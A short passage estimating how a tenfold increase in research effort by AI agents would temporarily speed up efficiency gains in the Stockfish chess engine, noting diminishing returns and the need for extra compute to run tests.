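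Based on the estimates for Stockfish, if AI agents increased research effort tenfold, efficiency would at first improve about 2.5 times as fast. Unless effort kept growing, the pace would then fall as further gains got harder to find, and would return to its old level after fewer than three doublings of efficiency. The estimates measure effort in tests, so AI agents would speed up Stockfish's progress only if someone also supplied the machines to run the extra tests.
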